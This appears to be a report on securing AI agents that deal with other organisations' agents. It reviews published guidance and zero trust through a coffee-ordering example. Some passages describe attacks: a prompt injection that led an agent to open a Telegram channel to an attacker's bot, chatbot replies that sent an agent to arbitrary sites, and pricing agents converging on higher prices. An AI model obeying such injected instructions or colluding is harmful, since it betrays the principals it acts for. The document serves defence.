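# Security Guidance for AI Agents That Deal with Other Organisations' Agents

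## What changes when interacting agents answer to different organisations?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model works in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, observes the result, and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a company whose agent approves refunds or someone whose agent looks for a cheaper phone contract. When agents of different principals deal with each other, each side is the other's counterparty.

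A company's rules, credentials and monitoring cover the systems it runs. A trust boundary is the line beyond which they no longer apply by default. Agents have begun to buy, book and bargain across that line. When they do, no single party can inspect, log or switch off everything that affects the outcome, so any security measure that relies on one party being able to do so needs to be re-examined.

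### What a single owner can do

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the controls available to an organisation that governs every agent in a system. That organisation's security team can set every permission, read every log, test the whole system and shut it down.

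Permissions depend on knowing which agent is acting. The team can register agents in the same access-management system that covers staff and give each running copy of an agent its own identifier. When an agent delegates part of its task and some of its authority to another agent, the team can make that authority shrink at each step. It can also have the system check authority at every sensitive action, rather than only at the start of a long task.

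The logs can hold each agent's actions, the messages between agents and the intermediate results, so that an investigator can rebuild the sequence that led to a failure. Testing the whole system means running all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration they will run in, and deliberately causing faults, for example by removing a sub-agent, corrupting a message or delaying a reply. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. A stop signal to a supervising agent can pass down to every sub-agent it has launched, and time limits stop any that miss it.

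None of this is easy even for a sole owner. Agents act faster than reviewers can read. Some harms emerge from many individually reasonable actions, so that a perfect log still contains no culprit. The number of possible states of the system grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and no test programme covers them all. But a sole owner who finds a gap can close it without asking anyone's permission. (Owning, in this sense, does not mean building. Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent.)

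### A café chain and a roaster

Suppose a café chain runs a buying agent that orders coffee beans. A roaster runs a selling agent that quotes prices, agrees quantities and dates, and passes orders to the warehouse. Both firms want the sale, but they disagree about the price.

The café chain can cap its own agent at $5,000 an order, but it has no control over what the roaster's agent may do. It cannot decide which tools that agent can call, whether the agent may pass the chain's order history to somebody else, or how it weighs an instruction from the roaster's sales director against the terms of a contract. The chain may not even know which model the roaster uses. The roaster is in the same position with the chain's agent.

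When two organisations' agents interact, each organisation logs only its own side. Suppose 40 sacks arrive where the chain expected 14. The chain's log shows what its agent sent and what came back. The steps by which the roaster's agent arrived at 40 are in the roaster's log, which the roaster may have commercial or legal reasons not to hand over. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that nobody holds a unified trace, because each organisation has its own logs, retention policy and audit tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a compromised financial agent at one firm slightly alters a revenue projection, a trading agent at another firm makes a large trade based on it, and the auditors cannot trace the bad trade back to its origin. The logging problem exists even without an attacker, because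 the two firms keep separate records.

Testing suffers most when agents answer to different organisations. In an example from Reid and colleagues, two agents share a structured record of an order: coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent handles the record correctly by its own firm's conventions, so each firm's own tests can pass. A firm that cannot get the real counterparty into a sandbox can build a stand-in, perhaps a second copy of its own agent, but Reid and colleagues list this as a fallback with less validity than joint testing. The coffee order suggests why, since a copy of the buyer's agent would read the date exactly as the original does and the test would not reveal the mismatch.

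An organisation can shut down only its own agent. The chain can stop its buying agent at any moment, but the roaster's agent keeps running and still has any acceptance it has already received, so the beans may already be on their way.

Each firm therefore keeps the four powers over its own agent but loses them over the interaction. Firms have always dealt with suppliers whose staff they could not audit, instruct or dismiss, and they have used contracts, references and courts to manage the risk. Reid and colleagues accept that separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers carry over from human organisations, but they see several differences with agents. Agents act at machine speed, so a failure can spread before a person steps in. One flaw can recur in every copy of an agent. Dismissal and liability do not deter software. Language models also tend to treat an incoming request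 as legitimate, because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever is writing to them. A human sales clerk who reads "your director has approved 60% off" will probably ring the director. Whether the roaster's agent does anything comparable depends on how the roaster built it, which the café chain cannot inspect.

### Three tiers of shared governance

The café chain and the roaster might have a contract or trade through the same marketplace. Reid and colleagues sort such arrangements into tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

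Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It trusts the agents based on their provenance, which it knows because it deployed them, and it can apply every control itself. For example, the café chain governs both its stock-counting agent and its buying agent.

In federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under rules that all the organisations have accepted. Trust rests on this shared framework, which the participants may negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace operator. The framework has a contractual layer (obligations, liability, dispute resolution) and a technical one (message formats, shared identity systems, monitoring across all participants). Each organisation governs its own agents, while the framework governs interactions between organisations. The chain and the roaster could sign a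 standing agreement that defines "deliver", the date format to use and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within one international framework.

In open environments, agents share no authority or set of rules. An organisation can trust a counterparty only as far as what it can verify during the interaction allows. An organisation can control only its own agent: what it may do, whom it may deal with and how much it may risk. Anything more has to come from voluntary standards and public infrastructure that many parties build together, and Reid and colleagues describe most of that infrastructure as immature. Suppose the café chain's usual roaster runs out of beans and the buying agent searches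 the web for another. It then faces this situation when it gets a reply from something claiming to be the sales agent of a roaster nobody at the chain has heard of.

The tiers are cumulative, so everything that can go wrong among the chain's own agents can still go wrong once one of them also deals with outsiders. The tiers do not always match the legal boundaries between companies. Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean a division or even a team, so a large company whose divisions have different interests may face federated problems internally. Because the least trusted connection determines the tier, a buying agent that talks to a contracted roaster while consulting an unknown agent on the web is, for security purposes, in an open environment. The contract still binds the roaster but does not cover the unknown agent.

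### How much of this exists

In mid-2026, not very much changes in practice. Reid and colleagues based their snapshot of how companies use agents on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They thank ten people for that help, so the snapshot reflects the views of a small group. They found that companies mainly used agents in two ways. Internally, companies used them for work that a person or a program could check, above all coding. Externally, they used them under strict guardrails for narrow tasks, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering customer queries from a handbook. Systems designed to connect several agents were rare even inside one company. Most of the start-ups also sold narrowly scoped agents.

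When agents negotiate between firms, usually only one side is automated. Pactum runs agents that bargain for Walmart, within set parameters, with human representatives of its suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL and Ryder, mostly with people at the carriers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) described agents already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale, while companies were still working out how much authority to give them.

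Customers of Lio, a procurement start-up, give its negotiating agent more autonomy as their confidence in it grows. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* reports an October conversation with Lio's chief executive on a podcast of the investment firm a16z. At first, the agent only proposes a move in each round of bargaining, and an employee approves it before it goes out. Later, customers let the agent negotiate alone, first over thousands of dollars and then over hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in strategic contracts worth hundreds of millions. The chief executive defends using an imperfect agent for purchases under $50,000 on the grounds that companies never used to bargain over them at all. This argument comes from a vendor and covers only the risk of a worse price. An agent that leaks the buyer's maximum price to every supplier it talks to does damage that the company would have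 avoided by not negotiating.

Sales with agents on both sides are still mostly a prospect. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 4 December 2026), an article by researchers at the software company Salesforce, still sets its example in the near future. In it, a personal assistant looks for a sedan under $35,000 and talks to the sales agents of three dealerships.

Agent use grew faster in consumer shopping over the autumn. Meta released a personal agent, Muse, in September. Cheq, a security firm that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over the 45 days after the launch of Muse and a rival called Instinct, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that shopping-agent traffic on the commerce platform commercetools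 in the week of Black Friday was four times its level a month earlier, and that most of it came from personal agents. The most detailed figures are in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, a fraud-prevention company, which uses data from its network of merchants and counts only orders placed by agents themselves. Between 26 and 30 November, these orders were at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

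All three companies sell services to online merchants, and their figures are all multiples, which look dramatic when the starting point is tiny. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that a November analysis by the consultancy Bain put AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic, and that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. It also reports that when the card network Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Agent-placed orders are growing very quickly but are still a small part of retail.

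For security, though, *how* these agents buy may matter more than how many there are.

### Crossing a boundary without noticing

Reid and colleagues warn that companies may classify a service as under singular governance because they built it for human customers or suppliers. Once a customer sends an agent instead, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern. This makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, their statement elsewhere in the framework that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there.

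Suppose the roaster's selling agent started as a chat window for café managers. It was the only agent involved, so the roaster's security team treated the system as internal, testing it against human questions and sizing the review process for human typing speeds. Then the café chain hands ordering to its buying agent, which types into the same window. The roaster has changed nothing, and no alert goes off because the messages are still polite requests for coffee. But the café chain's decision means the roaster is now running half of a two-company agent system that it has never tested.

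Which tier the roaster is in depends on details it may not have considered. Reid and colleagues place a customer in the federated tier if the customer is authenticated, has agreed to the business's terms, and can be relied on by the business to keep them. Everyone else is in the open tier. The same chat window can therefore serve customers from both tiers within the same hour.

Some shopping agents check out through a commerce protocol, an interface that a store offers to agents. Others use the store's normal web pages as a shopper would, filling the basket and typing in the card details. On Forter's network, the share of agent-placed orders made through normal web pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Muse, which uses the normal pages, accounted for 53% of orders in the later week, so one company's product launch probably explains much of the rise.

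These orders are not all unnoticed crossings. Forter noticed them, for one thing, and a store that buys such detection can too. Nor is every one of them an encounter between agents, since a plain checkout page plans nothing. The description fits when the store has put an agent of its own behind the page, to answer questions, grant refunds or set prices. What the figures do establish is that a store cannot infer from the absence of an agent interface that it has no agent customers. Blocking all automation is the obvious response, and Forter advises against it, because the rules that stop bots would also turn away paying customers' agents. (Forter has an interest in that advice, though the reasoning holds up.)

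A store can also give other organisations' agents an official way in. Walmart lets customers use Muse to find deals through its own Agent Gateway, as PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes, and card networks have set up programmes that let merchants recognise when an agent is making a payment. An official channel lets the retailer set rules for the agents that use it, but it doesn't stop agents from reaching the store in other ways.

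Crossings can also start from a company's own side. An agent may find a link in a counterparty's message, or a suggestion to continue on another channel, and follow it out of the environment the company had planned for. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape and cite a proof of concept by security researchers at Zenity Labs. Zenity used a prompt injection (text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction) to compromise an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The agent set up a new chat connection over the messaging service Telegram, and from then on accepted and answered messages from a bot the attacker controlled. The same would happen to the café chain if its buying agent left the marketplace, where both firms had accepted the rules, because a message from the seller's side included a more convenient address.

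## Does published agent security guidance assume a single owner?

If the roaster's security team notices that some of its customers are agents and looks for advice, it will find plenty. Cyber security agencies, standards bodies, a cloud provider and the Singapore government have all published guidance on securing AI agents. Nearly all of it suits singular governance, where one organisation is in charge of every agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states this limit openly. Most of the other publishers do not, but several of the controls they recommend would work as written only for someone with access to the other party's agent. Some guidance is an exception, and some of those exceptions are good. There is also a serious argument that agents need no separate kind of guidance.

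### How far the controls reach

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the widest backing of the published guidance. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it together in May 2026. It contains more than a hundred recommendations for people who develop, sell or operate agents. A company can follow many of them regardless of whose agent its own is dealing with. Others require access to or control over the other agent, and some require much more of it than others.

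The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry that ties the identity to an authorised role. The operator should periodically reconcile the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key "not present in the trusted registry". An operator can refuse another organisation's agent without any power over it, but needs that power to reconcile the registry. The café chain could enter the roaster's selling agent in its own registry, but it has no way to find out whether the roaster retired that agent last night or put a different model behind the same key. Refusing unlisted agents could also lose the roaster business, because an unlisted agent that contacts it may be a new customer, whereas one found inside a single company is a mistake or an intruder.

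Lists of this kind have a poor reputation among identity specialists. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, told NIST in March that ad hoc allowlists and manual key registration were among the failures behind many agent risks. The café chain could easily end up with both if it kept a registry of its suppliers' agents by hand.

The agencies also recommend "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions", so that the operator can observe every exchange. The two firms' separate logs of their conversation ought to match. But the chain has no log of what happens when the roaster's selling agent passes the order on to a warehouse agent, which is also an inter-agent interaction. To have a unified record, the chain would need to read the roaster's logs, in a format both firms use, with some assurance that nobody had edited them.

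Under governance, the agencies call for "centralised policy decision points for each action". A policy decision point is a component that decides whether to allow a caller's request. It is a standard part of zero trust, a security approach in which a system checks every request, wherever on the network it comes from. The café chain can put one in front of its own ordering system to decide whether its agent may order 40 sacks. It cannot control what the roaster's agent does afterwards, because those actions don't pass through the chain's systems. To cover each action, the chain would need a veto over what the roaster's agent does within the roaster's business. If the roaster also has a decision point, control is split between the two, and neither firm's policy binds the other.

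The agencies' most demanding recommendation is that operators monitor everything an agent does, "including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". Their list covers prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, but a counterparty normally sees only inputs and outputs. Better tooling would not change this, because the roaster has a strong reason to refuse access to its agent's prompt, which may well contain the lowest price it will accept. The agencies also advise comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. The chain never approved the objectives of the roaster's agent, which presumably include charging the chain more.

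Attestation looks more promising. The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code", and one company's agent can in principle give such a proof to another company. The chain would still have to know what code to expect, so either the roaster discloses it or somebody both firms trust vouches for it.

A company can follow much of the guidance without any control over the other organisation's agents. For example, the agencies tell operators to validate inputs, keep permissions to the minimum, lower an agent's trust score when it behaves oddly, and hold high-impact actions for human approval.

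### An outside agent as a purchased part

The agencies illustrate each of their five classes of risk with a scenario. Three of the scenarios are explicitly about one organisation and its own agents. The other two describe agents that share a task and don't mention a second organisation.

In the scenario closest to the café chain's position, an agent handles procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits its permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate. The vendors play no part in the attack, although they have an obvious interest in persuading such an agent to act in their favour.

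The guidance covers outside agents under the heading "Third-party components", which groups them with tools as "tools and other agents". The dangers listed there include an attacker publishing a malicious agent under a name similar to a legitimate one, a developer introducing a vulnerability, and a user sending a request to the wrong place. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend measures like those used when buying software: checking that a component comes from a trusted source and is up to date, keeping a registry of approved components, restricting agents to listed tools and versions, and consulting guidance on the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's parts.

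This is good advice about components. A company can inspect a component and reject it before installing it, and the supplier usually wants to keep the customer happy. The café chain exchanges messages with the roaster's agent without ever installing it. The roaster can change the agent between messages, and the roaster's interests partly oppose the chain's. Inspecting the agent beforehand could not establish how it will behave in the next round of bargaining.

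In the guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also list network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation's network), system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of high-impact actions that a person should review. Taken literally, this would include every message from a buying agent to a supplier's agent. A company that followed both rules would have few unsupervised dealings with other firms' agents, and so would have little need for guidance on them.

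That is a fair defence, but it has two weaknesses. First, some companies already go further than the rule allows. Lio's customers, for example, let its agent negotiate large purchases alone. Second, the rule covers only the agents a company deploys, not the agents other organisations use to deal with it. If the roaster switched off its own agent, the café chain's agent would still fill in the roaster's order form.

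The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), has the same scope and intended readers, and the same limit to low-risk tasks. The Centre issued it in July and last modified it in September.

### The same assumption elsewhere

NIST is the most open about its scope. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. They limit it to enterprise uses "where greater control and visibility can be maintained" and exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the initial effort, though they say later rounds could cover public-facing or individual agents. All three sample uses are in-house: helping staff with calendars and documents, analysing security data, and developing and deploying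 software. They do raise the wider issue by asking reviewers whether to tie an agent's identity to organisational boundaries.

A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, starts from the institute's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Each overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. (The project's name dates from October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The project lists five planned uses, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Its page has a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no overlay for agents yet. News coverage of the concept paper suggests that NIST is starting with agents used inside one organisation. ExecutiveGov described the paper's agent examples as operating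 within an organisation, and Digital Health Insights described the single-agent case as copilots and coding assistants that act inside a company's environment.

In agent security guidance, a "trust boundary" often lies within one organisation rather than between organisations. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* describes boundaries between public, internal and privileged zones set up by a single AWS customer. The customer puts each zone on its own network segment, lists the identities that may call each agent, and sets alarms for any change that would open an unauthorised path between zones. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of a governance framework from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives five scenarios in which one of a firm's agents corrupts the work of another. In one, a compromised fraud-detection agent gives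 false clearances to the agent that processes payments.

The AWS guidance shows why internal rules can fail when applied to other companies' agents. AWS wants agents "accepting instructions only from authorized coordinators" and "rejecting requests from agents outside their trust boundary". Instructions and requests are much the same inside a company, but they differ a great deal between companies. The roaster's agent should refuse an instruction from the café chain to cut the price by 60%, but if it also refuses requests, it cannot sell coffee. AWS mentions external-facing agents only when it warns against guarding them alone while trusting everything internal, so it seems to assume that readers have already secured them.

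Singapore's framework goes further than these, though it also starts from a single deployer. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January launch notice, presents it as a guide for enterprises. The current version 1.5, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May and was updated in June. IMDA, the infocomm and media regulator, advises organisations to issue and track all agent identities through one central system and to have agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. For structured messages to work between firms, the firms must share a format and, as the 18 bags and 18 crates of coffee showed, interpret it the same way.

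IMDA's map of responsibility covers the model's developer, the providers of platforms, tools and applications, the deployer, and the deployer's end users. They all supply or use the same agent, so the map leaves out the principal of another agent on the other side of a deal. IMDA also assumes that customers are people. It advises the deployer to tell them that they are dealing with an agent, give them a human contact, and ask them to double-check what the agent tells them.

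The security community OWASP released the newest of these documents, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, on 10 November 2026 through its Gen AI Security Project. According to its summary, the document is for developers, security architects and defenders and covers "single-agent and multi-agent environments". The term "multi-agent" doesn't specify who owns the agents, since it applies both to six agents at one bank and to a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's.

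| Guidance | Intended readers | Agents the reader does not run | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Third-party components, to vet before use | Counterparties with opposed interests; logs shared between firms |
| OWASP Gen AI Security Project, November 2026 | Developers, security architects, defenders | Summary covers multi-agent environments without specifying owners | Not evident from the summary |
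| IMDA, version 1.5, May 2026 | Organisations that deploy their own or a vendor's agents | A warning that testing gets harder across organisations; contracts and disclosures for suppliers | How two firms would test or keep logs together |
| Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | Agencies and enterprises that adopt agents | Possible later work | External agents from untrusted sources, by stated choice |
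| NIST control overlays, in preparation | Organisations that use or develop AI | A multi-agent overlay is planned | No agent overlay yet |
| AWS, undated | AWS customers who build agents | Agents should reject requests from beyond the boundary | What an agent in the public zone may accept from a stranger |
| FINOS, undated | Financial firms | None; the boundaries separate a firm's own agents | Agents of clients or of other firms |

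### Passages about other people's agents

The best counter-evidence comes from Singapore, where IMDA added a discussion of systemic and multi-agent risks in version 1.5. IMDA warns that outcomes become harder to test for and anticipate once agents cross organisational boundaries, especially when a company cannot see the other system's internals. In one example, which requires more than one owner, pricing agents at different firms observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. IMDA also writes that identity management needs to extend to agents that interact across organisations.

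In one of the framework's case studies, Google and three Singapore government bodies tried out an agent that operates a computer through its screen. One of the agent's jobs was to test the safety of third-party chatbots, so the team tested what would happen if an attacker set up a chatbot with harmful instructions in its replies. In some instances the agent went to arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot had told it to. The suggested remedies included a list of permitted websites and changes to the agent's prompt. The agent's operator can apply both without help from whoever runs the chatbot.

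However, when IMDA advises companies on managing outside agents, it goes back to treating the outside party as a supplier. It says companies should settle security and data protection by contract, ask what the agent can do and how it handles data, and look for features such as per-agent identity tokens and logs of tool calls. If those features are missing, companies should consider another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent. A software vendor's customer can ask for all of this, and the café chain could ask its regular roaster for some of it, but a shop can hardly ask it of every shopper's agent at the checkout.

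Two companies in the case studies limit outsiders' access to their systems or agents. The drug maker MSD confines agents built into its vendors' software to the vendor's own product by default, because the vendors may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross platforms. Stability Solutions, which runs 26 agents across the company, gave its first external-facing agent a separate memory with curated data, and its employees vet what outsiders write before the agent receives it. Both precautions are sensible, but MSD's avoids cross-platform actions and Stability's depends on human vetting, which would not keep up with thousands of agents. Stability expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes safer and more reliable.

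The six agencies come close to addressing the problem in their advice on analysing whole systems. They warn that tools may act outside a system's monitoring boundary and that local logs rarely give full visibility. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between components as well as in faulty parts. It suits a failure like the misread coffee order very well, but the analyst needs a description of the whole system, and each firm can describe only its own half unless the other cooperates.

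NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo also look beyond the enterprise in *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments on the concept paper. They concede that in consumer-facing settings companies have "little to no control over the agentic identity". Companies may struggle even to tell an agent from a person, particularly when the person has given the agent a password. FIDO, a standards body for logins, is in the early stages of work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative to cover reliable interaction among agents from different vendors and platforms.

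### The agencies' case for existing frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for managing AI risks and other security risks in one framework, rather than treating AI security as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on software and hardware, operate over networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As companies build AI into more of their work, the distinction between AI risks and other security risks fades. A single framework keeps governance consistent and lets companies use proven principles such as layered defences, access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. The agencies think this matters especially for agents, whose autonomy can amplify conventional weaknesses.

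Their scenarios support this view. The procurement agent did its damage because the organisation gave it too much access and reviewed its permissions only once. Organisations were making this kind of mistake long before language models. Fisher and Galluzzo reach a similar view in NIST's blog post. People share their passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in configuration files, grant broad access, and approve requests without thinking. Standards that would prevent much of this already exist. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password.

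The argument compares AI with other software and doesn't address the difference between one owner and several. The café chain can agree with all of it and still have no access to the roaster's logs. But its defenders can add that ordinary security has always dealt with outsiders. Websites authenticate strangers, companies accept logins from their partners' systems, and browsers check the certificates of sites they have never visited. If existing frameworks already contain the tools for this, guidance on agents can refer to them and focus on what is new.

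The main disagreement is over how far this extension works. The agencies write that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. The OpenID Foundation, whose own standards are among the existing tools, attributes many of the risks to "trust governance", including unsigned metadata and weak ways of revoking credentials, rather than to technology such as token formats or encryption. A company can correct such failures among its own agents by setting rules, but when agents from different companies interact, somebody has to decide whose registry counts and who may remove an agent from it.

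Someone from Hushmesh, a company working on a different architecture, raised a related objection in a comment on NIST's post. A firm that accepts another firm's agent also depends on that firm's operators, key management and policy systems, and these dependencies accumulate as more agents join the chain. The commenter has an interest in persuading readers that current standards fall short, but the observation is sound. The café chain can use a valid credential to identify the roaster's agent, but not to check how carefully the roaster guards the key.

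The agencies' case is therefore strong for systems the reader owns. For dealings with another organisation's agents, existing frameworks supply many of the tools but leave open whose rules those tools should enforce. That question rarely arises inside a company, because someone there already has the authority to set the rules.

### Why the advice goes to one organisation

A recommendation needs a reader who can carry it out. The six agencies open each group of practices by naming its audience (developers, vendors or operators), all of whom can change something about their own agent. If the agencies recommended that the café chain and the roaster keep a unified log, both firms would have to agree first, and a security agency that issues advice cannot make them agree. Addressing one organisation is the quickest way to get anything done, and a firm cannot deal safely with other firms' agents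 until it has secured its own.

The way institutions produce guidance also encourages them to assume a single owner. NIST's cyber security centre wants its identity project to produce a practice guide, with example systems that it builds in its own laboratories from commercial products. It could build two mock companies there, but it would control both. AWS documents the networks and access policies it sells, and each customer can configure only its own.

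Demand also explains some of the single-owner focus. In mid-2026 companies still used agents mainly for internal work and narrow external tasks, so advice for a single owner met most readers' needs. This hurts firms like the roaster, whose security team could follow every item and believe it had covered the whole system. A plain statement of scope, like the one by Booth and colleagues, would at least warn them.

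NIST may still extend its own guidance. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. In November the demonstration project was still being planned and was due to start with enterprise agents.

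## Who enforces zero trust when no party owns the whole system?

Of the existing security frameworks, zero trust seems the most likely to work between companies, because it assumes that no network is safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to align their agent controls with it. They refer readers to the standard account, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which NIST published as SP 800-207.

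Older network security guarded the boundary of a company's systems. Once logged in inside that boundary, a user could reach a great deal, and so could an attacker who got past it. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside, so a system built on their principles checks every request and grants only the access the task needs.

### How a zero trust system decides

Three components share the work. The policy engine grants, refuses or withdraws access and records its decision. The policy administrator carries the decision out, by issuing any credential the session needs and opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits in the path between requester and resource, where it lets the connection start, monitors it, and cuts it off when the administrator signals. (The engine and the administrator together make up the policy decision point that the six agencies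 want for every agent action.)

The engine draws on several kinds of information:

- the request itself, including the software that sent it;
- a database of subjects, meaning people and programs, with the privileges of each;
- a database of assets, with the known condition of each device, such as its software versions, patches and integrity;
- the requirements of the resource, such as a second login factor for sensitive data;
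- threat intelligence, meaning reports of new attacks, flaws and malware.

Activity logs also matter because the better engines take history into account. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly requests more than 100, such an engine can raise an alert even though each request is permitted.

Rose and colleagues note that threat intelligence is likely to be the only input to the access decision that an outside service controls. The company supplies the rest, which is easy when the requester is one of its own laptops but much harder when it is another organisation's agent.

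An enforcement point also cannot apply rules to what happens beyond it. Rose and colleagues compare it to airport security, where passengers pass the checkpoint once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted equally. They therefore advise companies to place enforcement points as close as possible to each resource.

### An order for 14 sacks

Suppose the café chain's buying agent wants 14 sacks of Colombian coffee at $310 each, or $4,340 in all, and both firms have built what Rose and colleagues describe. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes this arrangement for agents. Each trust domain (the systems that accept identities from one authority) has a gateway at its edge. The gateway acts as an enforcement point and consults that domain's own decision point. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working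 document for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and it expired in September after six months.

The order first reaches the chain's gateway, where the chain decides whether its agent may send it. Strictly speaking, an enforcement point guards a company's own resources. The roaster's ordering service doesn't belong to the chain, so the chain has to treat its own purchasing account as the protected resource. Its engine has good information for the decision, because the chain issued the agent's identity, chose its prompt, set the $5,000 limit and knows how much coffee the cafés have left, but the chain does not know what the roaster's agent will do with the message.

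When an order leaves the chain, the gateway exchanges the agent's internal credential for a narrow, short-lived one that is valid at the roaster. The roaster's gateway then decides whether to let the order in. The roaster's engine can verify that the credential is genuine and current, that the chain has an account in good standing, and that 14 sacks is a normal quantity for this customer. The roaster's asset database lists the software on its own employees' laptops, but for the chain's agent it contains only what the chain chose to report, if anything. The engine cannot determine whether anyone at the chain wanted the order, or whether an attacker took over the buying agent an hour ago.

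Now the roaster's selling agent reads the order, looks up the stock and prepares an entry in the order book. The roaster can put one enforcement point in front of the stock database and another in front of the order book. The chain has no say over the selling agent or these enforcement points. The roaster knows its own stock and lowest acceptable price, but it can only guess at what the chain needs.

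The chain then receives a reply stating that only five sacks of the Colombian remain, but that the roaster can send 16 sacks of a similar coffee at $305 if the chain confirms within ten minutes. The chain's gateway can check that the message came from the roaster and that nobody altered it on the way. It can also scan the text for known attack phrases. But the reply doesn't request access to anything, and it arrives within a connection that the chain's engine already approved, so the engine has very little on which to base an access decision.

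The buying agent reads the reply and accepts. The chain's gateway lets the new $4,880 order through because it comes from the right agent, the supplier is approved and the total is under the limit. Only the roaster knows whether it was really short of Colombian coffee.

### The case for carrying zero trust over

A defender of zero trust can reply that it worked at every step. Each firm guarded its own resources with its own engine, and neither needed the other's permission. If the roaster's agent had been malicious, the chain's spending limit would still have held.

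The text of SP 800-207 supports the case for applying zero trust between companies. Rose and colleagues hold that an environment the company owns deserves no more trust than one it doesn't, and they expect the network to include devices that the company neither owns nor can configure. The idea goes back at least to the Jericho Forum, which popularised the case against relying on a perimeter in 2004. Two companies with no shared perimeter are therefore close to the situation zero trust was meant for.

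SANS, a security training organisation, says that zero trust applies directly to agents, with a proxy between an agent and its tools that authenticates and authorises every action. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) extends zero trust to connections with outside agents, under the name Zero Trust Agentic Access. Before connecting, a company's agent would verify the outside agent's capabilities, location and reputation as well as its identity.

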